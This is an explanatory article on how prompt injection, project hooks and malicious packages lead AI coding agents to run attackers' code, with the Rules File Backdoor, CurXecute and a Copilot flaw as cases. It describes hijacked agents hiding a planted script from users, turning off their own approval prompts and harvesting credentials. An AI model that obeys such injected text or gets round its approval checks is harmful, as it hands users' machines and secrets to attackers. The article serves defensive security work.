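# Remote code execution through AI coding agents, and how isolation limits the damage

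## How outside text or files can make a coding agent run an attacker's code

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and edit files and run commands. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI), Cursor and GitHub Copilot are among the best known. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent explores the project, changes the code and runs programs until the tests pass. As it works, it reads a lot of text that the developer didn't write and may never have looked at, such as other contributors' source files, documentation, bug reports, web pages and the output of other people's programs.

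*Remote code execution* means that an outsider can run code of their choice on someone else's computer. In most software, an attacker needs a programming error to do this. A coding agent runs commands by design, so an attacker may only need to influence what the agent reads or the project it opens. They can do so through *untrusted content*, which is any file, page or message that someone the user doesn't trust could have written. An attacker needs little access to put such content in front of an agent. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) ranks attackers by what they can do, and the weakest can only post issues, comments and proposed changes to a project, or publish a web page.

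A flaw in a specific product usually receives a CVE number, a public identifier consisting of a year and a serial number. Many also have a severity score from 0 to 10, where 7 and above is high and 9 and above is critical. The score measures how severe a flaw is, not how many people have exploited it. CVE numbers suit only flaws that a vendor can patch, so there is none for the general tendency of language models to act on text they read, which so far has no patch.

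### The agent's loop

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the word *harness* for the layer around the model that provides its tools and manages what it sees. The harness is ordinary software, and it does all the acting. The model only produces text. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The harness assembles the context: the vendor's standing instructions, a list of available tools, the conversation so far and the user's request. It often adds an *instruction file* from the project, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which it loads as standing guidance.
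2. The model reads all this and either writes a final answer or proposes an action, for instance reading a file or running a command.
3. The harness checks the proposal against its permission rules. It may show an *approval prompt*, a request that the user confirm the action. Then it carries the action out.
4. The harness adds the output to the context and sends everything back to the model.

The cycle repeats until the model replies without proposing an action. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of how widely developers on GitHub use coding agents, defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, and aims to complete a goal.

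Anthropic's developer documentation gives an example in which a model is asked to fix failing tests. In the first turn, the model requests a run of the test suite, which shows three failures. In the second, it requests the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, and all three pass. It reports the fix in the fourth turn. In each of the first three turns, the harness adds file contents or program output to the context, and another contributor could have written any of that text.

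Text that enters an agent's context tends to stay there. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that each new prompt in Codex normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, until the conversation grows so long that the harness replaces it with a summary. Codex also gives each item in the first prompt a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. These roles influence the model but don't guarantee how it will behave. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything ends up in a single sequence of tokens, the units of text a model processes, and that models cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from.

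A harness can track where text came from even if a model cannot. For a session that a developer starts, *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) treats the developer's request, the configured system prompt and the developer's private settings as trusted. It treats everything from the project folder or a command's output as untrusted, including the project's own configuration files, since any contributor can change them.

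### What a command can reach

A command that the agent runs normally has the privileges of the person who started the agent. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any command the user could, including build tools, package managers, system utilities and scripts. Bouras and colleagues call this a confused-deputy problem, an old computer-security term for a program that has one party's authority but lets another party steer it. Here the harness has the user's authority, but the model chooses which files and commands to use it on, and the model may have just read a stranger's text. Bouras and colleagues distinguish three kinds of action: reading, writing and executing. Executing is by far the broadest, because one unrestricted command can read secrets, contact the network, install software or rewrite a project's history.

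On a developer's laptop, the attacker's code can reach the source code of every project on the disk, the keys that log in to servers, the credentials for cloud accounts and often the browser's stored sessions, which keep the developer logged in to websites. A laptop on a company network can usually also connect to internal systems that the public internet cannot reach. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that hijacked assistants searched test machines for cloud credentials and login keys, created new user accounts, changed authentication settings, and set up scheduled jobs that would preserve the attacker's access. The attacker did not have to plan every step. One assistant, told only to find cloud credentials, started by scanning the whole disk, then narrowed the search to the home directory by itself because the full scan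 was too slow.

A *CI runner* is the machine that runs a project's automated builds, tests and reviews (CI stands for continuous integration). It holds few personal files, but it does hold *secrets*, which are passwords, keys or tokens that grant access to a system. These may include a token that can change the project's code and the credentials for publishing a release, so damage from an attack on a CI runner can spread further than damage on one laptop. An attacker obtained the publishing secrets of Cline, an open-source coding agent, which led to an unauthorised version on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Willison notes that this version did nothing more dangerous than install another agent, OpenClaw. The same credentials could have been used to deliver any other code to the people who updated.

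Outsiders' code gets to this position in several ways, and they differ in how much the model has to do with it.

### Text that persuades the model

In *indirect prompt injection*, a model reads material that contains hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. Suppose a stranger writes in a project's README that automated tools should display today's date before they start work. A developer then asks a coding agent to explain the project. The agent opens the README, the model takes the sentence for a project convention and proposes a command to display the date, and the harness runs it. The command is harmless, but a stranger chose it and it ran on the developer's machine.

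Real attacks can look ordinary. Bouras and colleagues imagine a doctored test that prints an official-looking notice about a changed signing key and asks for an edit to an ordinary source file. If the agent makes the edit, the attacker can forge logins. The notice mentions no forbidden file or suspicious program, so a rule that blocks known dangerous commands would not stop the attack.

A better-behaved model helps, since the attack works only if the model follows the injected instructions. Liu and colleagues measured success rates between 41% and 84% against mid-2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot. By May 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, attackers in one prompt-injection benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5 to 6% of cases when they could adapt over 100 attempts. The two tests differ too much for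 a direct comparison, but the 100-attempt figure matters because an attacker who can post a bug report can keep posting new ones.

Low reported attack success rates may also overstate how well a defence works. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each one. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, reports that the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported success rates for most were near zero. Willison considers 99% a failing grade in application security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

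A malicious instruction may give the model no reason for suspicion when the user pastes it in. In February 2026, as part of an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded a colleague to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine setup work, but one step was to send out the machine's cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 tries. Strictly speaking, this was direct injection because the instruction came from the user, which is why defences built around the user's intentions missed it.

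The approval prompt is supposed to catch what the model misses. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of the requests they saw, and paid less attention as the requests piled up. In current versions of Claude Code, the usual starting mode uses a classifier, a second model that sorts actions into safe and risky, to review most actions in the background instead of asking the user. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six harnesses, all using the model GLM-5.2, on coding tasks with planted instructions. When a separate model reviewed permission requests, 29.2% of the checks for attack effects were positive, compared with 95.6% under automatic approval. Because the reviewer was software, the gap does not show how well a tired human would do. Automatic approval also raised the share of legitimate work completed from 77.1% to 95.4%, which partly explains why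 people switch it on.

The harness can also refuse actions without anyone judging the text. In CapScope, built by Bouras and colleagues, a model predicts which files and commands a task will need from only the user's request and the names of the project's files. The harness freezes that list before the agent reads any file contents, and gives each sub-agent (a helper that handles part of the task) only the portion it needs. In the doctored-test example, the sub-agent that runs the tests has no permission to edit source code, so it can do no harm even if it treats the notice as genuine. Across five small Python repair tasks, the planted action was carried out in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope and in 33 to 47 of 75 under the more permissive arrangements. CapScope caused almost no loss in completed repairs.

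### Code that the project starts by itself

Some attacks don't involve the model. Many harnesses let a project supply settings, and some settings name a program to start. A *hook*, for example, is an action that the harness performs automatically at a set moment, such as the beginning of a session. A harmless hook might print a greeting whenever a developer opens the project's folder. The harness would run this action, chosen by the project's author, before the developer typed anything or the model read anything.

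Harnesses guard against this with a *trust dialog*, which asks users whether they trust a project's contents when they open it. The dialog only protects users if none of the project's code runs before they answer. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to trust the project. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings during startup, found a hook there and ran it before asking about trust. A user only had to clone a repository (copy it to their own machine) to review someone's proposed change, then open it in the agent. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code ignore the project's settings until the user accepts the dialog.

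Cursor's command-line agent had a similar fault in the summer of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* traces it to a feature meant to keep the agent away from the developer's working files. The feature made a fresh copy of the project, then ran setup instructions from a file in the project. Cursor fixed the fault three days after the security firm Manifold reported it, but classed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory.

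Even with a correctly placed trust dialog, the user still has to decide whether to trust the project. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examined what happens after the user agrees. It found that in both Codex and Claude Code, project-controlled code could run before the first prompt, with no reply from the model and no approval of a command. Codex already had a separate review step for hooks, but the researchers got the same result through other configuration. A reviewer therefore has to find every place where a project can name a program, because an attacker needs only one. The researchers advise treating the decision to trust a project as equivalent to running its setup script. That seems right, but the dialog's wording makes the decision sound less serious to someone who only wants to look at the code.

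Even a model that recognised every malicious instruction could not prevent these attacks, because the harness runs the attacker's code before consulting the model. The remedies are to change the harness or isolate the whole program.

An attacker can also use injected text to make the agent change project settings, which then run the attacker's code. In CVE-2025-54135, a flaw cited by Bouras and colleagues, injected text led Cursor's agent to create a configuration file for an outside tool, and this resulted in remote code execution. The model only wrote a file, which looks less dangerous than running a command. Permission rules that restrict an agent's commands but let it edit files freely can fail this way if it can edit the files that control the harness.

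### Ordinary work on malicious code

Developers constantly run code that other people wrote. Installing a package can run a script that the package's author supplied, and running a test suite executes the project's code. Suppose a developer asks an agent to install a project's dependencies, and one package includes an installation script that prints a thank-you note. The agent runs the script just by following the developer's instruction, without anyone tricking the model. If the package's author were malicious, the script could copy the developer's keys instead.

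In two of Zhu and colleagues' benchmark tasks, a required installation or validation step could by itself contact an outside address and send it a planted marker. The attack effects appeared in 57.1% of checks when the harness allowed network access and in 0.8% when it did not. This protection did not depend on the model noticing the attack. Blocking the network also reduced completed work by 24.5 percentage points, nearly all of it in steps that legitimately needed the network.

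Permission lists do little against this. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own system, a test runner that the harness rightly allows will load the project's modules and run whatever they contain. Liu and colleagues found that attacks could still succeed when the assistant had no command-line access and could only edit files, because it could write malicious calls into source code that the developer would later run during normal work.

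A better model would help somewhat. It might read an installation script before running it, or question a package whose name is one letter away from a famous one. But the user has asked for the installation, developers type the same command every day, and the harmful code may be in a dependency of a dependency that the model never reads. A model that refused whenever it didn't know the contents would have to refuse most software development.

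This danger is much older than coding agents, and developers who have never used one face it too. Anthropic observes that the typical Claude Code user already installs packages from untrusted sources several times a week. Coding agents add a second hazard because any outside resource can carry text that the agent may follow as instructions, as well as code that runs. The established precautions (fixing versions, verifying signatures, reviewing source) address the code but not the text. An audited connector to GitHub, for instance, will still deliver a README that contains malicious instructions.

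### The lethal trifecta, and why code execution is worse

The best-known rule for judging an agent's exposure comes from Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection". In June 2025 Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect private data and send it out. Any web request can carry the data, even one that only loads an image. A coding agent in its usual configuration has all three capabilities. Willison considers removing one of them the reliable fix, and outside communication is generally the easiest to remove.

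Vendors promptly fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities behind the dozens of data-theft demonstrations that Willison had collected by then, usually by closing the channel through which the data left. This prevents the theft but leaves the model just as vulnerable to malicious instructions, which can do other harm if the agent can run commands. Code that cannot send anything out can still delete files, insert a weakness into a product's source, or install a program that starts again later. Code execution also tends to supply whatever part of the trifecta is missing. An agent with no tools for reading private documents or sending messages can do both if it can run arbitrary commands on a machine with access to those documents and a network connection.

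Willison acknowledged in November 2025 that the trifecta covers only data theft and that prompt injection brings "even nastier risks". He was discussing Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which widens the third capability, external communication, to include changing state, meaning any lasting change to files or systems. Under the rule, until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following within one session: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent must be supervised by a person or some other reliable check.

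The rule is demanding for coding agents. In Meta's own example, an internal coding agent needs access to production systems and the power to change them, so it must not process untrusted input, and Meta proposes filtering everything it reads by author. An agent under that restriction could not read a public bug report. Posting on the forum Hacker News as simonw (2025), Willison pointed out that the rule treats untrusted input combined with the power to change state as safe if no private data is present, even though this combination can still do harm. The objection is strong for coding agents, because a corrupted source file or release can harm the people who run it without exposing any private data to the agent.

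Both rules apply only to what a model reads. They don't cover a hook that runs at startup or a malicious installation script, because neither relies on persuading a model. The damage these can do depends on how much of the machine their code can reach.

Developers have several established ways to limit what a coding agent can reach. A *sandbox* is a boundary, enforced outside the model, on what a program may read, write or contact. A *container* is a group of isolated processes that share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor separates it from the host. None of these restricts programs that run outside it. As Bolin described Codex in January 2026, its sandbox covered only the built-in tool for running commands, and tools that users connected from elsewhere had to enforce their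 own limits.

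## Before 2025: unsafe project folders and injected instructions

Coding agents inherited two older security problems. Long before coding agents existed, a downloaded project could run its author's code on a developer's machine. From 2022, people also knew that a model could act on instructions hidden in the text it was processing. Toolmakers had partial answers to the first problem, but hardly any to the second.

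### Projects that run their own code

Most developers use Git, a program that records a project's history and exchanges changes with other copies of the project. Git keeps its records in a hidden folder inside the project, together with its settings and any *Git hooks*, which Git's documentation defines as programs that Git triggers at certain points in its work. A hook might check a change for spelling mistakes before Git records it. Some of Git's settings can also start programs.

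A stranger who could supply either of these could run code on the developer's machine, so Git leaves both out when it clones a project. Git's manual therefore describes cloning an untrusted repository and looking through its history as generally safe. Running Git inside a hidden folder that someone else prepared, which might arrive in a compressed archive, is not safe.

Bugs have occasionally let a project run code while it is being cloned. GitHub's *Vulnerability announced* (2014) describes a flaw on Mac and Windows machines that let a crafted project overwrite Git's settings during cloning and so run commands. GitHub responded by rejecting uploads of such projects. GitHub's *Git clone vulnerability announced* describes a later flaw, fixed in Git 2.30.2, that also let a project run code during cloning.

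A different weakness became public in April 2022. Git looks for the hidden folder in the current location, then in each folder above it. On a shared computer, one user could put a prepared folder above another user's work. The victim's copy of Git would find it, apply its settings and run the attacker's commands with the victim's privileges. LWN's *Git security fixes released* points out that the victim didn't need to type a Git command, because some command-line prompts run Git automatically to display a project's status. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) warned that many other development tools also run Git in the background.

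Git fixed this flaw, CVE-2022-24765, by checking folder ownership. It now stops searching when it reaches a folder that belongs to a different user, unless the developer has listed that folder as an exception. Git 2.37.1 closed a way around the original check that July, according to CVELogic's *CVE-2022-29187*.

Ownership is only a rough guide to trust, though. A developer who unpacks a stranger's archive normally becomes the owner of the files, so the check passes even though the stranger wrote them. Coding agents also run Git, and some of the flaws researchers found in these agents in 2026 involve Git features.

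Building a project also runs its author's code, because the *build script* that turns source code into a working program can contain any command the author chooses. *Workspace Trust* (Dias, 2021) lists installing packages, building, automated testing and debugging as activities that execute a project's code. Less obviously, an editor may load a linter (a program that checks code for errors and style) from the project's folder instead of the user's installation.

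*Install scripts* extend the problem to code from outside the project. They have legitimate uses, such as preparing a component for a particular type of computer. In 2016, the CERT Coordination Center warned in *npm fails to restrict the actions of malicious npm packages* that a worm could use them to spread across most of the npm registry. When installed, a malicious package could copy itself into other packages that the victim published. It would then reach the users of those packages more easily because npm did not lock dependencies to one version by default. In *Package install scripts vulnerability*, npm acknowledged the problem and said it could not guarantee the safety of packages on its registry.

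npm kept running these scripts automatically until version 12, which asks the user to approve them. Checkmarx, a security company, welcomed the change but doubted that developers would review every request carefully. It also expected some attackers to move their code into the package itself, where it would run once a program imported the package.

### Asking whether the user trusts the authors

Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, at first dealt with these dangers separately, giving each feature that could run a project's code its own permission prompt. Dias, a member of the VS Code team, calls this a losing game of "Whack-a-Mole". Users faced a series of slightly different questions, none of which covered the whole project, and each newly discovered danger added another prompt.

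The editor's May 2021 update replaced this with Workspace Trust, a single decision for the whole folder. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Update Improves Workspace Trust, Jupyter Functionality* (2021), the dialog asked whether the user trusted the files' authors. A user who answered no could still read and edit the files, but only in *Restricted Mode*, which disables features that might run the project's code. The team asked about authors because the editor cannot determine whether code is malicious, but the user may know where it came from. In August 2021, Microsoft attributed similar work on its larger Visual Studio product to real attacks on developers, including malware that spread through open-source projects.

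Before settling on the dialog, the team tried opening projects in Restricted Mode with an unobtrusive notice, and asking whether to trust the folder only when a feature required an answer. People ignored the notice. In user studies, they assumed that they had broken something and spent their time troubleshooting. The team then decided to show the dialog as soon as users opened a folder. To make up for the interruption, it let them trust a parent folder and everything inside it with one click.

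The default has since moved back towards the earlier design. According to Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* documentation, as of December 2026, new folders open in Restricted Mode with a banner across the top, and the terminal and AI agents don't run in this mode. The documentation also warns that the feature cannot stop a malicious extension (an add-on to the editor) from ignoring the restrictions.

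Once the user trusts a folder, Workspace Trust offers little further protection. In February 2026, after a report of attacks through malicious repositories, a VS Code team member argued that users who trusted a malicious project would still be vulnerable even if automatic tasks were off by default (Visual Studio Magazine, *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo Based Attacks*, 2026). That's true, but people often open a project to find out whether they should trust it.

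Restricted Mode works well when a person is the reader, because it separates looking at code, which is fairly safe, from running it. An agent weakens this distinction because the text it reads can affect what it does next. VS Code's documentation warns that any file might enter an agent's context and cause a prompt injection, and it advises users to review a project before enabling agents in it.

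### Instructions hidden in data

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that instructions in a text could divert GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, from translating it. He asked for a French translation, but the text contained an instruction to write something else. GPT-3 followed that instruction, even when the prompt included a warning that the text might contain tricks. Willison's *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) named the attack "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection.

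SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection attack, a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, and the visitor types something that the database treats as part of the command. The standard remedy is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Willison hoped that language models might one day also accept instructions and data separately. One OpenAI model already had separate fields for them, but instructions injected into the data field still worked. By April 2023, Willison thought a real separation would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the existing design of language models.

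David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A database handles commands and data differently, so a fix can enforce that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Labels on the text, such as the roles that Codex assigns, are part of that input, so they change how likely the model is to follow an injected instruction but can't rule it out.

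Users also often want a model to follow instructions it finds. A developer who asks an agent to set up a project expects it to carry out the installation steps in the README, even if a stranger wrote them. The agent therefore can't ignore every instruction in a file. It has to pick out the ones that fit the user's request, and an attacker can write instructions that appear to fit.

Early discussions of prompt injection mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced *indirect* prompt injection, in which the instructions are in material that the model retrieves for someone else. They tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page open in a user's browser. Invisible text on the page could control what the chatbot told the user. The chatbot's filters blocked some prompts when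 a user typed them but not when they came from a page.

The researchers also built mock applications with tools such as search and email. In one, an injected email made the model forward the same instructions to the user's contacts. In another, the model saved injected text in its long-term notes, and the text took effect again when the model read those notes in a later session. The paper compares processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, but only as an analogy. The injected text was English that steered a model, and the mock applications had no tool for running commands on a computer.

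Greshake and colleagues' closest test to a coding agent used GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a developer typed. Instructions hidden in a package's comments could influence its suggestions, but the attack was "very sensitive to context" and much less effective in larger applications. They noted that importing a malicious package already lets its author run code. The injection was harder to detect, because automated tests don't examine comments and only a human reviewer would notice it.

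### The confused deputy

Security researchers have called this kind of misused authority a "confused deputy" since the 1980s. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could use a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write usage statistics to a protected folder, which also held the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records because it had permission to write there.

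The compiler had authority from both the company and the customer, and couldn't specify which it was using. Hardy's solution was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would have to supply a capability for the output file, so they couldn't direct the compiler to a file they had no right to change.

Hardy observes that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler an extra permission. Something similar happened when language models gained permission to run commands. If a model that only summarises web pages follows a stranger's instruction, the user gets a bad summary, but if the model can run commands with the user's privileges, the stranger may get control of the machine.

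David C thinks the comparison only partly holds. Programmers can correct an ordinary confused deputy by making it use the right authority for each request, but a language model is "inherently confusable" because it doesn't reliably keep different people's requests apart. The remaining option is to limit what a confused model can do. David C cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. If applied strictly, this rule would let a coding agent do almost nothing after it read a public bug report. CapScope, described earlier, is less drastic and closer to Hardy's approach, since it fixes an agent's permissions before the agent reads any file contents.

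### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

In 2024, two benchmarks measured how often agents followed injected instructions. The first, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. In one, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and a review contains an instruction to book an appointment. The benchmark gives the agent this review as a search result and checks whether it tries to make the booking. An attack that steals data counts as successful only if the agent retrieves the data and sends it to the attacker.

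An agent built on GPT-4 complied with the attacker's request in 24% of cases, although its prompt included an instruction to avoid harmful actions. The rate rose to 47% when the request came after a fixed phrase instructing the model to disregard its earlier instructions. A version of GPT-4 trained to use tools complied in about 7% of cases with or without the phrase. Claude 2's rate fell from 11.4% to 3.4% when the phrase was added, perhaps because it made the attack more obvious. Attacks succeeded more often in places that normally hold free-form text, such as the body of a social media post, than in restricted fields such as the name of a calendar event.

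InjecAgent simulated its tools and tested only short exchanges. Its attacker-controlled text contained only the malicious instruction, whereas a real attacker might hide it in a believable review. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made the setting more realistic. Its agents had to choose their own tools and complete 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking applications. Pairing these tasks with attackers' goals produced 629 security tests. Ordinary software, rather than a language model, checked the final state of each application, for instance whether money had moved, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool a language model judging the result.

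The models the researchers tested solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Against GPT-4o, which they studied most closely, an injected message that correctly named the user and the model succeeded in 47.7% of tests. Picking the most effective of four wordings for each task raised success rates by another 10%. In the Slack environment, 92% of attacks succeeded. More capable models tended to be easier to exploit, probably because weaker ones often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they tried. A simple defence, which made the model choose its tools before reading any untrusted data and blocked all others, cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%.

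This defence fails if the agent can't choose its tools in advance, or if the user's task and the attack need the same tools, which happened in 17% of the tests. I expect that overlap to be much more common in software development, where an agent often needs to run commands and an attacker can use commands to do almost anything.

AgentDojo is designed so that others can add tasks, attacks and defences, and researchers still use it. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in its four environments. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a larger version with more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks. None of the four environments involves writing software, so the 2024 figures are a poor guide to how often attacks on coding agents succeed in real use.

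### The person who was supposed to check

Maloyan and Namiot divide coding assistants into three generations. The first, from 2020 to 2022, completed lines of code, and the second, from 2022 to 2024, answered questions in a chat. With both, the developer usually decided whether to accept a suggestion or run a command, so an injection still had to get past a person to succeed. The third generation, from 2024, could edit files and run commands itself. Approval prompts were meant to preserve the old safeguard. This assumed that a person would read each command, understand it and refuse the harmful ones.

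There were already reasons to doubt this. In 2021, VS Code's developers had seen users ignore security notices, and in 2023 Greshake and colleagues had warned that the risks would grow as models became more autonomous and people supervised them less.

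## 2025: the first documented takeovers of coding assistants

By 2025, the most popular coding assistants could edit files and run commands for many developers. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2025) reports that GitHub Copilot had more than 15 million users early that year and that Cursor gained over a million in less than two years. Over the following months, researchers showed several ways an outsider could take control of these assistants.

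### New connections and the approval prompt

Assistants gained access to the *shell*, the program that runs a developer's typed commands. Instruction files, which Cursor calls rules, also became popular, and developers began to swap them. Over 33,000 GitHub users had starred one public collection of Cursor rules. A developer who copies a rule file from such a collection gives the assistant standing instructions written by a stranger.

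The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is a common format for connecting a model to outside tools and data, such as Slack, GitHub or a database. A program called an MCP server makes the tool's data and actions available to the model. Some of these servers run on the developer's machine, and the editor starts them with a command listed in a configuration file. MCP therefore added two risks. It exposed the model to more text from strangers, such as Slack messages, and it created another file in which a line of text could start a program.

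GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes approval prompts as Copilot's primary defence against both prompt injection and the model's own errors. A tool could require the user's confirmation before it ran. The editor always asked before installing an extension or using a tool from an MCP server, but it didn't ask before reading a file, because constant prompts would have been tedious.

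The editor's developers therefore had to decide in advance which actions were harmless enough to skip the prompt, and they sometimes got this wrong. A researcher working for GitHub looked for malicious actions that needed no confirmation and found several. Copilot could fetch pages from a list of trusted websites without asking, but it checked addresses so loosely that an attacker's site could pass as a trusted one. Instructions in a GitHub issue (a public bug report or request) made the agent read the user's GitHub access token and send it to an outside server. A second tool, for previewing local websites, could also send out the token. VS Code now asks for confirmation before either tool opens a new address.

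File edits had a different weakness, because VS Code saved each change to disk before the user reviewed it. The buttons to keep or undo the change looked like an approval prompt, but "keep" did nothing. This matters little for ordinary source code, which does nothing until someone runs it, but is dangerous for a settings file that another program reloads as soon as it changes.

The researcher found that text in a tool's output could divert GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 from the user's request. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the most resistant, but it too could "be reliably tricked".

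### March: the Rules File Backdoor

Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, describes an attack that the security company Pillar Security named the Rules File Backdoor. The attacker had to get a doctored rule file into the victim's project, which they could do by posting it on a developer forum, proposing it as a change to an open-source project or including it in a starter template. The file looked harmless but contained instructions in Unicode characters that don't appear on screen, though a model receives them with the rest of the text.

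In Pillar's demonstration, a developer asked Cursor for a simple web page, and the page it produced loaded a script from a site the attacker controlled. The hidden text also included an instruction not to mention the script, so Cursor's reply left it out. Pillar demonstrated the same attack on Copilot.

This attack put malicious code into the developer's product, where it could harm the product's users, rather than running commands on the developer's machine. Human review failed because someone who checked the rule file before accepting it couldn't see the instructions, even on the GitHub page for approving proposed changes. Once accepted, the file would influence every later session by anyone working on the project, and it would often remain in copies that other people made of the project.

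Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February and to GitHub on 12 March. Cursor replied that users were responsible for the risk, and kept to that position after Pillar sent more detail. GitHub answered that users are responsible for reviewing Copilot's suggestions. GitHub's answer is reasonable for the generated page, where a careful reader could have spotted the script, but poor for the rule file, which would have shown that reader nothing wrong.

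On 1 May, GitHub (2025) began to display a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text. The warning makes the trick easier to notice, but it doesn't flag malicious rules in plain text, which people may also miss in a long file. Plain text may even work better for an attacker. In a different attack on Copilot, reported that summer on the security blog Embrace The Red, invisible instructions were often unreliable, and models commonly refused to follow them.

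### July: CurXecute

CurXecute, the Cursor flaw mentioned earlier as CVE-2025-54135, gave the attacker control of the developer's machine. In an example from *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025), the victim has connected Cursor to Slack. The attacker posts a message in a public Slack channel, and the victim asks Cursor to summarise their messages. Cursor fetches the attacker's message, which causes the model to "improve" the file that lists the victim's MCP servers by adding an entry containing the attacker's command.

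Two of Cursor's design choices turned this edit into code execution. Cursor started any newly listed server immediately, without asking the user. It also saved a suggested edit to disk before the user had accepted it, so the command ran even if the user clicked "reject". The attacker got the user's full privileges. The attacker only had to get the agent to read their text, and Abu points out that an issue tracker, a customer-support inbox or a search engine would have worked as well as Slack.

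NIST's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a more specific gap in Cursor's approval rules. The agent could write most files in a project without approval, but it needed approval to edit *dotfiles*, the normally hidden files that often hold settings. It didn't need approval to create them, so the attack worked on projects that didn't yet have an MCP configuration file.

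Abu's team at Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July, and Cursor merged a fix into its code the next day. Aim Labs published its account on 1 August. According to Abu, version 1.3 was the first release to protect users, but the official record lists 1.3.9. The flaw had a severity score of 8.6.

Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* covers a second Cursor flaw from the same weeks, known as MCPoison. This flaw also led to remote code execution through a configuration file, because Cursor failed to verify a change to the file.

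### August: an agent that could turn off its own approval prompts

The Copilot flaw CVE-2025-53773 was simpler. The standard version of VS Code on Windows, macOS and Linux had an experimental setting that turned off every confirmation, and a project's own settings file could switch it on. Copilot could write to that file without asking. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* shows how instructions in a source file led the agent to change the setting, which took effect at once, and then run the attacker's command without asking for confirmation.

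The attacker had to control something the agent would read, such as a source file, a web page or an issue. The approval prompt failed to contain the agent because the agent could remove it. In the demonstrations, the hijacked agent downloaded malware and connected the machine to a remote control server. The blog also describes, but does not demonstrate, a virus that would copy its instructions into the victim's other projects and spread when colleagues opened them.

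Johann Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red, reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June. Microsoft was already tracking it and released a fix in its August security update. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Ari Marzouk, an independent researcher, had each found it too. In late May, a GitHub researcher had used the same weakness to change the command that starts an MCP server. The calculator program he had chosen as a harmless test opened before he could review the edit. Since several people found the flaw within weeks, an attacker could probably have found it as well.

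Maloyan and Namiot say that Microsoft's patch made turning on automatic approval an explicit user action. GitHub describes wider changes to VS Code that stopped the agent from editing files outside the project. It also describes a protection, then still in testing, that would require confirmation for edits to sensitive files such as configuration files.

In a November post reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, Marzouk wrote that he had bypassed the August fix and that Microsoft had since patched the bypass (CVE-2025-64660). The bypass used a different kind of configuration file.

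### December: IDEsaster

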